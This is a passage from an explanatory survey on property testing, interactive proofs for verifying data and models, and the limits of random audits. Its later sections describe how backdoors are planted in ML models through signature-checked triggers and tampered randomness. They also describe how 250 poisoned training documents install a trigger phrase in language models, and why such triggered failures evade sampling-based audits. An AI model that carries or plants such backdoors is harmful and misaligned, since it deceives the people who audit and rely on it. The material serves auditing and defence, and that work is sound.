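| a trillion bits form two palindromes (epsilon = 1%) | 40 bits | 298 | on the order of a million |
| a classifier uses at most 5 of 10,000 features (epsilon = 1%) | 70 bits | 598 | about 2,200 |
| a dense graph with a million vertices is bipartite (epsilon = 10%) | a million bits | 11 | up to 4.4 million |

The last row is for a two-thirds chance of rejection, and the other rows are for 95% confidence. A proof of a million bits is long, but it is small compared with the graph's 500 billion pairs of vertices.

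Gur and Rothblum show that a written proof can also make any two-sided tester one-sided. The proof length and the number of extra queries grow only as a power of log n. Without a proof, a one-sided tester for majority has to read about half the string.

These savings depend on the verifier reading the proof before choosing its queries. If the verifier had to make its q queries before seeing a proof of p bits, a tester with no proof could test the same property with O(p·q) queries. Extremely short proofs can't help much either, because a tester could try all 2^p possible proofs itself. For almost all properties, the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to n even with a proof of n/100 bits.

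### Asking the prover questions

A verifier can often save more by questioning the prover than by reading a written proof. Gur and Rothblum describe a property for which any written proof requires either about √n bits or about √n queries, while an exchange of messages with the prover needs only a power of log n of each.

In 2013, Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson proved a result about such conversations that covers every property in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, states the result as a trade-off in which the number of queries multiplied by the number of bits the prover sends is about n, up to smaller factors. If the two numbers are equal, each is about √n. For an object of a trillion bits, that is about a million queries and a million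 bits of messages, ignoring the smaller factors. Under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, some properties in NC require a product at least roughly this large.

The protocol encodes the object as a low-degree polynomial. The verifier starts with the claim that the object has the property, and asks about the intermediate steps of a computation that decides the property. Each answer reduces the claim to a simpler one, until the remaining claim is about the polynomial's value at one point.

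Calculating that value would require reading the whole object. The claimed value could also be correct for another object that differs from the real one in only a few places. The verifier therefore runs many copies of the conversation in parallel and obtains many claimed values. If the object is far from the property, then probably no object within a small distance eta of it matches all of them. A further protocol can detect this with about 1/eta queries. A larger eta reduces the number of queries but requires more claimed values, and hence longer messages, because more objects lie within distance eta.

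### Claims about a distribution

Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur extended proofs of proximity to cover distributions in 2018. The verifier draws samples from an unknown distribution on N values, and the prover claims to know it.

An unaided tester needs on the order of N/log N samples to estimate the number of different values, the entropy or the distance from uniform. These estimates would be much easier if the verifier knew the probability p of each value it drew. The average of 1/p over the samples estimates the number of different values, and the average of log2(1/p) estimates the entropy. The prover can label each sample with its probability, but the verifier needs a way to catch false labels.

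Suppose a company claims that its customer questions are spread evenly over a million product codes, when they actually cover only half of them. In a simplified protocol, the verifier draws codes from the dataset, mixes them with the same number chosen uniformly from the full list, and asks the company to label every code with its probability. The company can't tell which source each code came from.

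The verifier then counts how many codes with each label came from the dataset and how many from the list. A code with probability p is p·N times as likely to come from the dataset as from the list, so the two counts should have this ratio. Checking the ratio ensures that the labels are right on average. But the company can still pass by labelling every code "one in a million", because codes with twice that probability balance those with probability zero.

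To catch this, the verifier keeps some samples from the dataset secret and counts how often they match the dataset codes that the company labelled. With 10,000 codes in each group, true labels would produce about 100 matches, but here there are about 200. Giving common and rare codes the same label always produces extra matches, just as an uneven distribution produces extra collisions in the uniformity tester. Counting matches takes on the order of √N samples.

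Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum proved in 2022 that about √N samples are enough for all three quantities. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) notes that their protocols need only two messages but require the verifier to keep some of its random choices secret. Chiesa and Gur had shown that if the verifier reveals all its random choices, the number of samples it takes times the length of the messages must be at least about the number of samples a tester needs without help.

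| Claim about a distribution on N values | Unaided samples | Samples with a prover | N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of values, entropy or distance from uniform | N/log N | √N | 72,000 or 1,000 |
| uniform on some unknown set of values | N^(2/3) | √N | 10,000 or 1,000 |
| uniform on all N values | √N | √N | 1,000 either way |

These figures leave out constants, smaller factors and the dependence on epsilon. A prover doesn't help in the last row because the uniform distribution is known in advance. The verifier could compute an honest prover's answers itself, so any protocol could be turned into a tester that needs no prover.

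*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extends the method to a much wider range of properties. Its protocol uses four messages and about √N/epsilon² samples. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, because the protocol relies on a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

### When the honest prover also has few samples

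In these protocols, an honest prover draws on the order of N samples, enough to learn nearly the whole distribution. An analyst who has only run a tester has far fewer. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, October 2025) shows that such an analyst often can't prove the result. For the property "uniform on some unknown set", either the honest prover draws on the order of N samples or the verifier needs about N^(2/3), as many as it would need alone. Similar results hold for collision probabilities, the number of values and the distance from uniform.

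Their proof shows that a verifier could otherwise produce the prover's evidence itself. Suppose we want to test whether a distribution D is uniform on half of N values. We make up N/2 extra values and build a larger distribution that draws from D half the time and from the extra values the other half, then shuffle all the names. If D has the property, the larger distribution is uniform on N values. An honest prover with few samples would send a short list of these values, and the verifier can't distinguish such a list from one that contains only made-up values. We can therefore write the prover's message without sampling D. If D is far from the property, the verifier still rejects, because no message should convince it to accept. This gives us a tester that works without a prover, so the protocol must use as many samples as unaided testing requires.

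The result doesn't cover every property. *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, December 2025) constructs artificial properties for which both parties save samples. In one example, the property is that all samples lie on the graph of a single unknown polynomial of degree d. An unaided tester needs more than d samples, because any d points could lie on such a graph. An honest prover can find a suitable polynomial from about d samples and send it to the verifier, who only has to check that a few hundred samples lie on its graph. Adding an unpredictable bit to each sample makes learning the whole distribution much harder than testing, while keeping these savings.

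### Proving that a dataset is not uniform

A verifier may need only a constant number of samples if the task changes. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) reverses the usual task, in which the verifier accepts the uniform distribution and rejects those far from it. Here the prover claims that the distribution is far from uniform. The verifier must accept if the distance from uniform is at least e2 and the prover is honest, and must reject if the distance is at most e1, whatever the prover does.

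They argue that a buyer is more likely to want this guarantee, since nobody pays for data that look like random noise. The protocol is simple:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin, and sends the prover either a sample from the dataset or a uniformly random value.
2. The prover guesses which it was.
3. They repeat this with new values, and the verifier accepts if enough guesses are right.

If the distance from uniform is d, the best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2. At distance 0.5, an honest prover who knows the distribution is right 75% of the time, while at distance 0.1 or less, no prover can be right more than 55% of the time. If the verifier accepts when at least 65% of guesses are right, 150 rounds are enough to keep both error probabilities below 5%, regardless of N. An unaided tester would need on the order of N/log N samples.

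Canonne and colleagues also give a version that reveals almost nothing else about the data, provided e1 is less than e2². But a dataset that repeats one worthless record is very far from uniform too, so a buyer would also need other checks.

An honest prover can also use fewer samples when the task is to prove that two unknown distributions are far apart. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025) study this task in *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, where the verifier must reject if the distributions are identical. For distributions over N values and any t up to N^(2/3), the verifier needs about t samples and the honest prover about N/√t, ignoring the dependence on epsilon. For example, if there are a million values and the verifier uses 100 samples, the honest prover needs about 100,000.

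### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its kind

A developer may claim that a model is nearly as accurate as any other in some class. An auditor can estimate the model's error rate from a random sample, but can't tell from an estimate of 10% whether another model in the class has an error rate of 4%.

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification for such claims. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard goal in learning theory. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains the motivation as the cost of collecting data and training a model a second time just to check the first. The verifier has some labelled examples of its own and must meet two conditions with high probability:

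- if the prover is honest, the verifier ends up with a model whose error rate is at most epsilon above the best in the class;
- if the prover is dishonest, the verifier either ends up with such a model or rejects.

For example, each model might return 1 if a number lies in one of up to 10,000 intervals, with epsilon = 10%. The developer divides the line into 400,000 pieces that each contain an equal share of the data, and reports how often the label is 1 in each piece. The auditor can calculate the best such model from this summary without any data. The intervals have at most 20,000 endpoints, so the pieces that contain an endpoint hold at most 5% of the data, and the summary loses little by ignoring how labels vary within a piece.

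The auditor still has to check the summary. It describes a distribution on 800,000 values, one for each combination of piece and label, so the auditor can use an identity tester to compare it with fresh examples. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 89,000 examples, compared with a million for learning the model from scratch. The developer may need more data than for training alone, because an identity tester can reject a summary that is only slightly inaccurate.

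The auditor doesn't need the summary to be accurate in every respect. Bun and colleagues show that PAC verification is closely related to their weaker test of whether two distributions match. However, the known protocols only cover fairly simple classes, not large language models.

### What a developer would have to give an auditor

Many claims about deployed models are simpler, such as "at most 2% of answers are harmful". *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how a developer can do most of the work of checking them. The auditor collects fresh inputs and sends them to the developer, who runs the model, scores every answer and returns the scores. The auditor then rescores a random selection of the answers.

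With 18,445 inputs, the average of the true scores is within one percentage point of the real rate with 95% confidence. If the developer misreports more than 1% of the scores, rescoring 299 answers exposes this with 95% confidence, so the auditor can check the claimed rate to within two percentage points by scoring 299 answers. In general, if g is the gap between the rates the auditor must accept and reject, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² inputs but only has to score on the order of 1/g answers. Couteau and colleagues prove that an auditor who can only draw inputs at random can't use fewer than on the order of 1/g² inputs when the rates aren't close to 0% or 100%.

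The developer must commit to a model before the auditor draws the inputs, and must return all the scores before learning which ones the auditor will check. The auditor must also run that same model itself to get the answers it rescores, because otherwise the developer could substitute better answers.

If a shared program generates the inputs from random numbers, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g of them. Neither party should be able to choose the random numbers, so Couteau and colleagues suggest using a public source such as a lottery draw. The result then applies to the program's inputs, which may differ from what real users ask.

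The developer and auditor must also largely agree on what counts as harmful. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for imperfect agreement works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the two sets of scores. If they disagree on 2% of answers and g is 5%, the developer scores on the order of 10,000 answers and the auditor 500, compared with 400 and 20 if they always agree. The two people who labelled conversations with the food-ordering chatbot disagreed on 8 out of 80, or 10%. With that much disagreement, the protocol could only distinguish rates more than 20 percentage points apart.

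## Proving that no small check can work

A lower bound on query complexity has to hold for every possible algorithm, including adaptive ones. The lower bounds for majority, two palindromes and uniform distributions all use the same method. Each compares a random object that should pass with one that should fail, and shows that an algorithm making few queries can hardly determine which one it is reading.

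### Yao's principle

Andrew Yao stated the general principle behind these proofs in 1977. Let G be a way of drawing random good objects and B a way of drawing random epsilon-far ones. A tester accepts objects from G with probability at least 2/3 and objects from B with probability at most 1/3, so the two probabilities differ by at least 1/3. The tester can toss all its coins before it starts, which amounts to picking a deterministic algorithm at random. The tester's difference is the average of the differences for these deterministic algorithms, so at least one of them must also have a difference of at least 1/3. To rule out every tester with q queries, it is therefore enough to show that the difference is below 1/3 for every deterministic algorithm with q queries.

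The proof is easiest when the values at any q places have exactly the same distribution under G and B. A deterministic algorithm always starts with the same query, and each later query depends only on the answers so far. Every sequence of answers therefore has the same probability in both cases, so choosing queries adaptively doesn't help. If the distributions only roughly agree, an adaptive algorithm might use its first answers to find places where they differ, so the proof has to show more, for example that no combination of values at q places is much more likely under G than under B.

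The converse of the principle also holds. If no tester with q queries exists, then there is a random mixture of good and far objects on which every deterministic algorithm with q queries fails.

### Why samples are not enough for linearity

The linearity test's third query, x + y, is the sum of its first two. A tester that gets the values of f only at random inputs can't choose a query this way, and it needs at least n − 1 samples. To prove this lower bound, let G be a uniformly random linear function, and let B be a function whose 2^n values are independent coin tosses.

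Suppose first that the q sampled inputs are independent, meaning that no group of them adds up to the all-zeros string. A linear function is the parity of the input bits at some set S of positions, so each answer gives one equation about which positions S contains. These q equations in n unknown bits are independent, so they have exactly 2^(n−q) solutions whatever the answers are. All 2^q combinations of answers are therefore equally likely under G, as they are under B. With three input bits, for example, each of the four possible pairs of answers at 110 and 011 comes from exactly two of the eight linear functions.

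Samples can help only if they are dependent, meaning that some group of them adds up to all zeros. Any particular group does so with probability 2^(−n), and there are fewer than 2^q groups. With q = n − 2 samples, the chance of a dependence is below 1/4, so the tester's probability of accepting differs by less than 1/4 between G and B.

We also have to check that B produces functions far from linear. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random function is within distance 1/4 of a particular linear function with probability at most exp(−2^n/8). There are 2^n linear functions, but even at n = 10 the chance that a random function is that close to any of them is below 10^(−52). So n − 2 samples are too few for any epsilon up to 1/4.

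For inputs of a million bits, a sample-only tester therefore needs at least 999,999 samples. The proof doesn't apply to the linearity test because that test's three inputs are dependent by design. In the three-bit example, a linear function's answers at 110 and 011 determine its answer at their sum, 101.

### Turning a tester into a conversation

Eric Blais, Joshua Brody and Kevin Matulef showed how to derive lower bounds from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something that depends on what each of them knows. Raskhodnikova demonstrates the method on k-linearity, the property of being the parity of exactly k of the n input bits.

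Alice has a set S and Bob has a set T, each containing k/2 of the numbers from 1 to n. They want to know whether the sets have an element in common. Even if they share a source of random bits, they must exchange on the order of k bits when k is at most n/2, as Bala Kalyanasundaram, Georg Schnitger and Alexander Razborov proved. A tester for k-linearity would let them do it as follows:

1. Alice takes f to be the parity of S, and Bob takes g to be the parity of T.
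2. Both run the tester on h = f + g, using the shared random bits so that they make the same choices.
3. Whenever the tester queries an input x, Alice sends f(x) and Bob sends g(x), and both add the two bits to get h(x).
4. They conclude that the sets are disjoint if the tester accepts.

The function h is the parity of the elements that belong to exactly one of the sets. If the sets are disjoint, there are k such elements, and each element the sets share lowers that count by two. For example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the parity of four bits, while {1, 2} and {2, 3} give the parity of bits 1 and 3. Different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so if the sets overlap, h is at distance 1/2 from every k-linear function and the tester must reject. Simulating a tester that makes q queries takes 2q bits of conversation, so q must be at least on the order of k. The best known tester makes O(k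 log k) queries.

A narrower property can be much harder to test. For a function of 10,000 bits, testing linearity at epsilon = 1% takes 303 queries, but testing whether the function is the parity of exactly 5,000 bits takes on the order of 5,000. The same argument also gives a lower bound for juntas. The parity of k bits is at distance 1/2 from every function of k − 2 bits, so a tester for (k − 2)-juntas can also tell whether the sets overlap, and therefore needs on the order of k queries.

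Alice and Bob can also add their answers as ordinary numbers, so that h takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Switching one input bit changes h by at most 1 if the bit belongs to only one set. If it belongs to both, switching it changes h from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0 for at least half of the inputs, and removing these jumps requires changing at least a quarter of the outputs. A tester therefore needs on the order of n queries to check whether switching one of a function's n input bits ever changes its output by more than 1.

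### How common hard properties are

Almost every property of a suitable size needs a number of queries proportional to n. The size matters because a random set containing half of all strings is trivial to test, since every string is very close to some member of the set.

Let P be a random set of 2^500 strings, each 1,000 bits long. We compare a random member of P with a string drawn at random from all 2^1000 strings of that length. The second string is almost never within 1% of P, meaning within 10 bit changes of a member. Each member has fewer than 2^78 strings within that distance, so fewer than one in 2^422 of all strings are that close to P.

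A deterministic algorithm that makes 490 queries accepts some fraction of all strings. Since P is a random sample of 2^500 strings, the algorithm will accept nearly the same fraction of P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two fractions differ by 1/4 or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2^497). Each such algorithm is specified by fewer than 2^490 possible queries, each with 1,000 choices of position, and 2^490 verdicts. There are therefore fewer than exp(2^493) such algorithms, so the chance that any of them can distinguish P from random strings is practically zero. By Yao's principle, almost every property of this size needs more than 490 queries, about half the string.

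These random properties have no short description, but even a property with simple rules can be hard to test, as Eli Ben-Sasson, Prahladh Harsha and Sofya Raskhodnikova showed. Each of their properties is the set of strings that satisfy a fixed 3CNF formula, a list of conditions that each involve only three bits. Anyone with the whole string can check the conditions one by one, but testing some of these properties takes a number of queries proportional to n.

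The construction starts with conditions that each require the sum of a few bits to be even, arranged so that a string can break just one of them and still be far from satisfying them all. A tester can detect the problem only if it reads every bit in a broken condition or in a broken sum of conditions. Adding many of the conditions together always gives one that involves many bits, so a tester that reads few bits can check only sums of a few conditions, which probably don't include the broken one.

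### Constraint problems on sparse inputs

Andrej Bogdanov, Kenji Obata and Luca Trevisan proved in 2002 that testing whether a sparse graph is three-colourable takes a number of queries proportional to n. Their proof also relies on independent equations. Consider a large system of equations such as x + y + z = 1, modulo 2, in which each variable appears only a few times. In one case, a hidden random solution determines the right-hand sides. In the other, the right-hand sides are set by coin tosses, and with enough equations no assignment satisfies much more than half of them. The left-hand sides can be chosen so that any small constant fraction of the equations are independent. The right-hand sides that a tester reads then look like coin tosses in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Replacing the equations with small pieces of graph turns this into a lower bound for three-colouring.

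*Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* (Fei, 2025) extends the result to a large family of constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs). In a CSP, the task is to find values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on a few variables. A type of CSP has bounded width if every contradiction can be found by repeatedly ruling out impossible combinations of values for small groups of variables. Two-colouring has bounded width because fixing one vertex's colour determines its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours' colours, and so on, which exposes any conflict. Equations with three variables each do not have bounded width.

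Fei proves that when each variable appears in a limited number of conditions, testing any type of CSP with unbounded width takes on the order of n queries. The result covers every type known to be NP-hard. It also covers using k colours to colour the vertices of a hypergraph with l vertices in each edge, so that no edge has only one colour. The only exception is k = l = 2, which is ordinary bipartiteness.

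### Reading little but computing for long

A query lower bound concerns only how much of the object a tester must read, so it holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power. As the table shows for fixed epsilon, the number of queries needed to test a property is a separate matter from how hard the property is to compute.

| Property | Queries to test | Deciding it from the whole object |
|---|---|---|
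| equations modulo 2 with three variables each have a solution (sparse) | n | fast |
| sparse graph is bipartite | √n | fast |
| sparse graph is three-colourable | n | NP-hard |
| dense graph is three-colourable | independent of n | NP-hard |

Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, study how much time a tester needs when it reads little of its input. For some properties, the known testers' running time is far larger than the number of queries they make. One such tester checks whether a string repeats with a period of at most (log n)/6. Its number of queries is polynomial in log log n, but its running time is polynomial in n. A faster algorithm might exist, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

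To show that some gaps are unavoidable, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues construct properties with almost any chosen query complexity q and a running time of at least t. Each object has two halves. The first must have a property based on the 3CNF construction, which takes many queries but little computation to test. The second must encode an input for which the answer to a hard yes-or-no question is "yes". Because any two codewords differ in many places, the encoding of a "no" input is far from that of every "yes" input, so the tester has to answer the question.

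One version of the theorem needs no unproved assumption. The hard problem it uses is to predict what each program does within a set number of steps and give the opposite answer. No fast program can solve this problem, and the known solution takes exponential time because it simulates every possible outcome of the program's coin tosses. For q = √n and t = n², the theorem therefore only places the running time between n² and about 2^(n^4). The stronger version lowers the upper limit to about n^2.01, but it assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

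### After the refutation of SETH

k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most k variables each. SETH was the hypothesis that, when k is large, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2^n settings. OpenAI's AI disproved it in October 2026. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refutes SETH, since SETH would imply that even 3-SAT takes exponential time.

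The stronger theorem of Ferreira Pinto and colleagues still follows from its assumption, but that assumption is now known to be false. Its construction also fails, because the second half of each object encodes a formula with about log2(t) variables that was meant to take about t steps to solve. The new algorithm solves it in t^(o(1)) steps, which is eventually fewer than any fixed positive power of t.

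This makes no difference for objects anyone could store. With t = n² and a string of a trillion bits, the formula has about 80 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

A weaker assumption might replace SETH. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch suggests assuming that 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. If c is 1/2, a similar construction should give running times between t and roughly t^(log t), a much narrower range than in the unconditional theorem.

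A lower bound for tolerant junta testing has also lost its support. Under SETH, tolerantly testing for k-juntas takes about n^k steps when the distribution of inputs is unknown. With 10,000 variables and k = 5, that would be 10^20 steps, although on the order of 100 labelled examples contain enough information. The bound could still be true, because its proof uses a fast junta tester to solve SAT and doesn't show how to build a tester from a fast SAT algorithm. The problem is also NP-hard regardless of SETH, so if P and NP differ, no tester runs in time polynomial in both n and k.

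The refutation doesn't affect query lower bounds or the unconditional theorem about running times, because none of them assumed SETH.

### Halfspaces and the k-SUM conjecture

Ferreira Pinto and colleagues prove another running-time bound that doesn't assume SETH. Estimating a function's distance from the nearest halfspace in d dimensions takes O(d/epsilon²) labelled examples if the distribution is unknown, but the best known algorithm runs for about 1/epsilon^d steps. They show that, if the k-SUM conjecture holds, any algorithm needs at least about (1/epsilon)^⌈(d+1)/2⌉ steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At epsilon = 1% and d = 10, ignoring constant factors, the task takes 100,000 examples and at least 10^12 steps, and the best known algorithm takes 10^20 steps.

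The k-SUM problem gives k lists of n whole numbers and asks whether one can pick a number from each so that the first k − 1 picks add up to the last. The k-SUM conjecture is that this takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ steps. For three lists, we can restate the problem geometrically by plotting each a from the first list at (0, a), each b from the second at (2, b) and each c from the third at (1, c/2), so that each list has its own vertical line. Three points, one from each list, lie on one line exactly when a + b = c.

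To turn this into a question about halfspaces, the proof replaces each point with two, one just above it labelled 1 and one just below it labelled 0. A line that passes between the two can classify both correctly, while any other line gets one of them wrong. The smallest possible error therefore depends on how many of the original points a single line can pass through. Estimating this error to within about 1/n shows whether any line passes through three of the original points. In d dimensions, the same method solves (d + 1)-SUM.

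The k-SUM conjecture was meant to hold for every k, but it is false for k = 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that solves 3-SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps instead of n². This barely weakens the halfspace result. The bound for each dimension depends on the conjecture for only one value of k, and in two and three dimensions the bound is about 1/epsilon², which is no more than the number of examples. Four dimensions is the first case with a real gap between the number of examples read and the computation needed, and the bound there relies on 5-SUM.

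Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend their improvement to four or more lists, so the gap still has support as of their October 2026 paper, but the evidence for it is weaker than before. The main reason to believe the remaining cases is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, and until that month nobody had found one for 3-SUM either.

Ferreira Pinto and colleagues prove a similar bound for Gaussian inputs without relying on any conjecture, but only for algorithms that learn about the data through approximate averages. For fixed d, such an algorithm needs at least (1/epsilon)^(c·d) averages for some constant c above 0. Many learning methods work this way, but some of the fastest don't. For example, solving a system of equations identifies a linear function of n bits from about n samples, while any method restricted to approximate averages needs exponentially many averages or needs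 them to be exponentially precise.

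## Rare and concentrated failures that random checks miss

Some of the worst failures affect so few places that the object is well within epsilon of the property, and a tester may accept it. Query lower bounds concern objects that are far from the property, so they don't cover these failures.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers and 100 of them are catastrophic. The error rate is one in a million, so an auditor needs about 3 million random checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An auditor who makes only 299 checks, which would give the same chance if the error rate were 1%, has a 0.03% chance of seeing one. Even 3 million checks would find only about three of the 100 on average.

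A uniform sample also measures how often failures occur, not how much harm they do. Suppose 1% of the answers contain a small mistake that costs $1, while each catastrophic answer costs $1 million. The total cost is $101 million, or $1.01 per answer. If an auditor averages the costs of 18,445 random answers, there is a 98% chance that the sample contains no catastrophic answer and the estimate is about one cent. If the sample does contain one, the estimate is at least $54. The average over many such audits would be right, but no single audit would give an estimate close to $1.01.

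The auditor could weight each answer by its harm when defining distance, so that the catastrophic answers account for 99% of it. But a distribution-free tester needs samples from the distribution that defines the distance, and nobody can draw those samples without already knowing which answers are harmful.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114 years.

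Testers usually repair each fault they find, so they might be able to predict the final failure rate from the trend across repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program. Its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to repair 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

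As testing continues, reliability improves more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

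They also derive a rule for software that has never failed. If a program has run for t0 hours without a failure and the tester has no other evidence, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For a 95% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 19,000 hours without a failure. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. A tester who starts out confident in the software can test less, but most of the final confidence then comes from that initial belief.

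Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results then matter more. The chatbot's auditor would face the same problem. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the 3 million checks produce about 3,000 false alarms and find three real failures.

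### Failures behind a trigger

The chatbot's failures are rare because each answer has a low chance of being catastrophic. Other failures are concentrated, occurring almost every time someone supplies a particular trigger and almost never otherwise.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Anyone who knows the phrase can make the model misbehave every time, but there are 10^25 possible phrases. A test prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 of them, so a billion prompts have at most a one in 10 trillion chance of containing a randomly chosen trigger. As with the single 1 among a billion zeros, choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help if the model's other answers reveal nothing about the phrase.

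The error rate depends on who chooses the inputs. An audit of ordinary traffic may correctly find almost no failures, but its guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. The random audits of model providers by Guo and colleagues work because cheating to save money is only worthwhile if it is frequent, whereas a backdoor can be worth installing for a single use.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that some triggers are impossible to find in practice, even with methods much better than random guessing. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company builds the model so that any application can be approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

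One construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original model. An auditor looking for an input on which the two models differ would have to forge a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do under standard cryptographic assumptions, even after seeing other inputs that trigger the change.

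An auditor who reads the model's code might notice the signature check. But for two simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the resulting model apart from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that researchers believe is hard.

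The bank could demand a proof that the company ran the procedure correctly. This works only if the bank supplies the random numbers or can verify that they are fair. The bank must also know which procedure to ask for, but many customers hire an outside company for its expertise.

### Poisoned training documents

An attacker who doesn't control the training can still install a backdoor by planting documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor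 and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of planted documents stays the same, so they become harder to find as the dataset grows. The table shows how many random documents an auditor must read to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 planted documents. These averaged 1,680 tokens, and the calculation assumes the same average for the other documents.

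| Training data | Planted share | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 86,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | 1.85 million |
| 10 trillion tokens, if 250 documents are still enough | 0.000004% | 71 million |

In each case, the auditor has to read about 1.2% of the dataset. The auditor must also recognise a planted document, which is easy if the document contains gibberish but may be hard with other kinds of poisoning. Redundant encoding would make later changes to the dataset easy to detect, but it can't help the auditor find documents that were already bad when the owner encoded the dataset.

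When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing chatbots on data with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of planted documents also mattered more than their share. But they studied only a few simple behaviours and didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

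### Harm that no single item shows

Failures can also be collective, where every item passes inspection but the set does harm. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one town and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another, and can give a plausible reason for each decision. A reviewer who judges each decision separately finds nothing wrong, however many they read. But comparing 1,000 random decisions from each town reveals the difference, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points.

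A modest random sample is enough here if the auditor knows which comparison to make, but with training data the auditor may not know. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) shows that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An auditor can train a model on the data and test its behaviour, but those tests may miss rare or triggered failures.

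### Sampling where failures are likely

An auditor who can predict where failures are likely can find them with far fewer checks. Suppose a program gives each of the chatbot's 100 million answers a risk score, and 90 of the 100 catastrophic answers score in the top 1%. That group contains a million answers, so its failure rate is 90 in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure, the auditor needs about 33,000 random checks within that group, compared with 3 million across all answers.

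The saving is a factor of 90 because the top 1% of answers contains 90% of the failures. If the score were no better than chance, that 1% would contain about one failure and there would be no saving.

The other 10 failures lie among 99 million answers, where another 33,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. If all those checks are clean, the rule of three still allows about 9,000 failures in that group. Auditors therefore can't infer much about the total from a clean result among the high scores unless they know what share of all failures get high scores. They usually estimate that share from past failures, which assumes that new failures will resemble old ones. Relative-error testers avoid this assumption by requesting random inputs where the function equals 1, but an auditor can't request random catastrophic answers.

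To estimate the total number of failures, the auditor must weight each failure found by the number of answers it represents. With 33,000 checks in each group, a failure among the high-scoring answers represents about 30 answers, and a failure among the rest represents 3,000. If the checks happened to find one failure in the second group, the estimate would rise from about 90 to over 3,000.

### Screening every item

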